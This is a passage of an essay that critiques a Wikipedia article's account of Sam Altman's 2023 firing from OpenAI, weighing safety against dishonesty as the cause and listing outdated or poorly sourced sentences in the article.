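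thezvi disagrees. He argues that Altman lost his job for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, and that Altman's allies spread the safety story to discredit people who worry about AI. Much of the evidence fits the first half of this. The Startup Fund, the treatment of Murati and the attempt to oust Toner would be serious matters at a company that made furniture. Hagey put the dismissal down partly to power struggles, according to Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. The second half is weaker, since people familiar with Sutskever's thinking had told The New York Times in the first days that he was worried about safety.

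OpenAI and thezvi, one of Altman's harsher critics, agree that safety was not the motive. Both had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI had customers to reassure and thezvi shares the worries about AI that people blamed for the affair. But their interests differed, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim.

Dishonesty looks like the cause of Altman's removal, and safety like a large part of why the directors thought they could not tolerate his dishonesty. Nothing in their later accounts suggests that they would have fired a chief executive who took the same risks but told them so. It is harder to say whether they would have fired one who lied only about money. The lead's phrase "his handling of artificial intelligence safety" suggests instead a quarrel over how much risk to take. The lead would be better supported if editors wrote that the board accused Altman of a lack of candour,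 and that former directors later said he had misled them about safety reviews, among other things.

Press accounts had been changing in the same way for some time. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described the original explanation as concern about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety", and added that Murati and Sutskever had since emerged as critics. In March 2026, the lead of Wikipedia's article on the removal still mentioned neither of them.

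### Wording left over from November 2023

Some sentences in the November 2026 copy were true, or nearly true, when somebody typed them and have been out of date for years:

- Altman is OpenAI's co-founder "and its former chief executive". He had the job back by 22 November 2023, as the lead says.
- "Taylor will chair the board." He has chaired it since the deal that brought Altman back.
- Altman and Brockman "will not reclaim seats on the board". Altman rejoined it in March 2024, which editors report in the very next paragraph.
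- "As of October 2023, the company is valued at US$80 billion".
- Investors "are considering legal action", in a sentence whose source dates from 20 November 2023.
- A share sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital "will continue" after Altman's return.

An editor reading the page from top to bottom could fix all of these in a few minutes, without new evidence or a discussion on the talk page. Editors have evidently been adding material without rereading the whole page, since they cited The New Yorker within two days but left Altman described as a former chief executive for three years.

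Other faults are more serious than an outdated tense. Editors still write that Brockman resigned as chairman, but the board removed him from that post and he then quit the company. In the paragraph based on The New Yorker, they report that Altman told Murati his team was doing "opposition research" on her. Somebody marked this "citation needed", although the next sentence ends with a footnote to the magazine. Editors should remove the tag if that footnote covers the claim. Otherwise, Wikipedia's policy on living people requires them to remove the claim at once.
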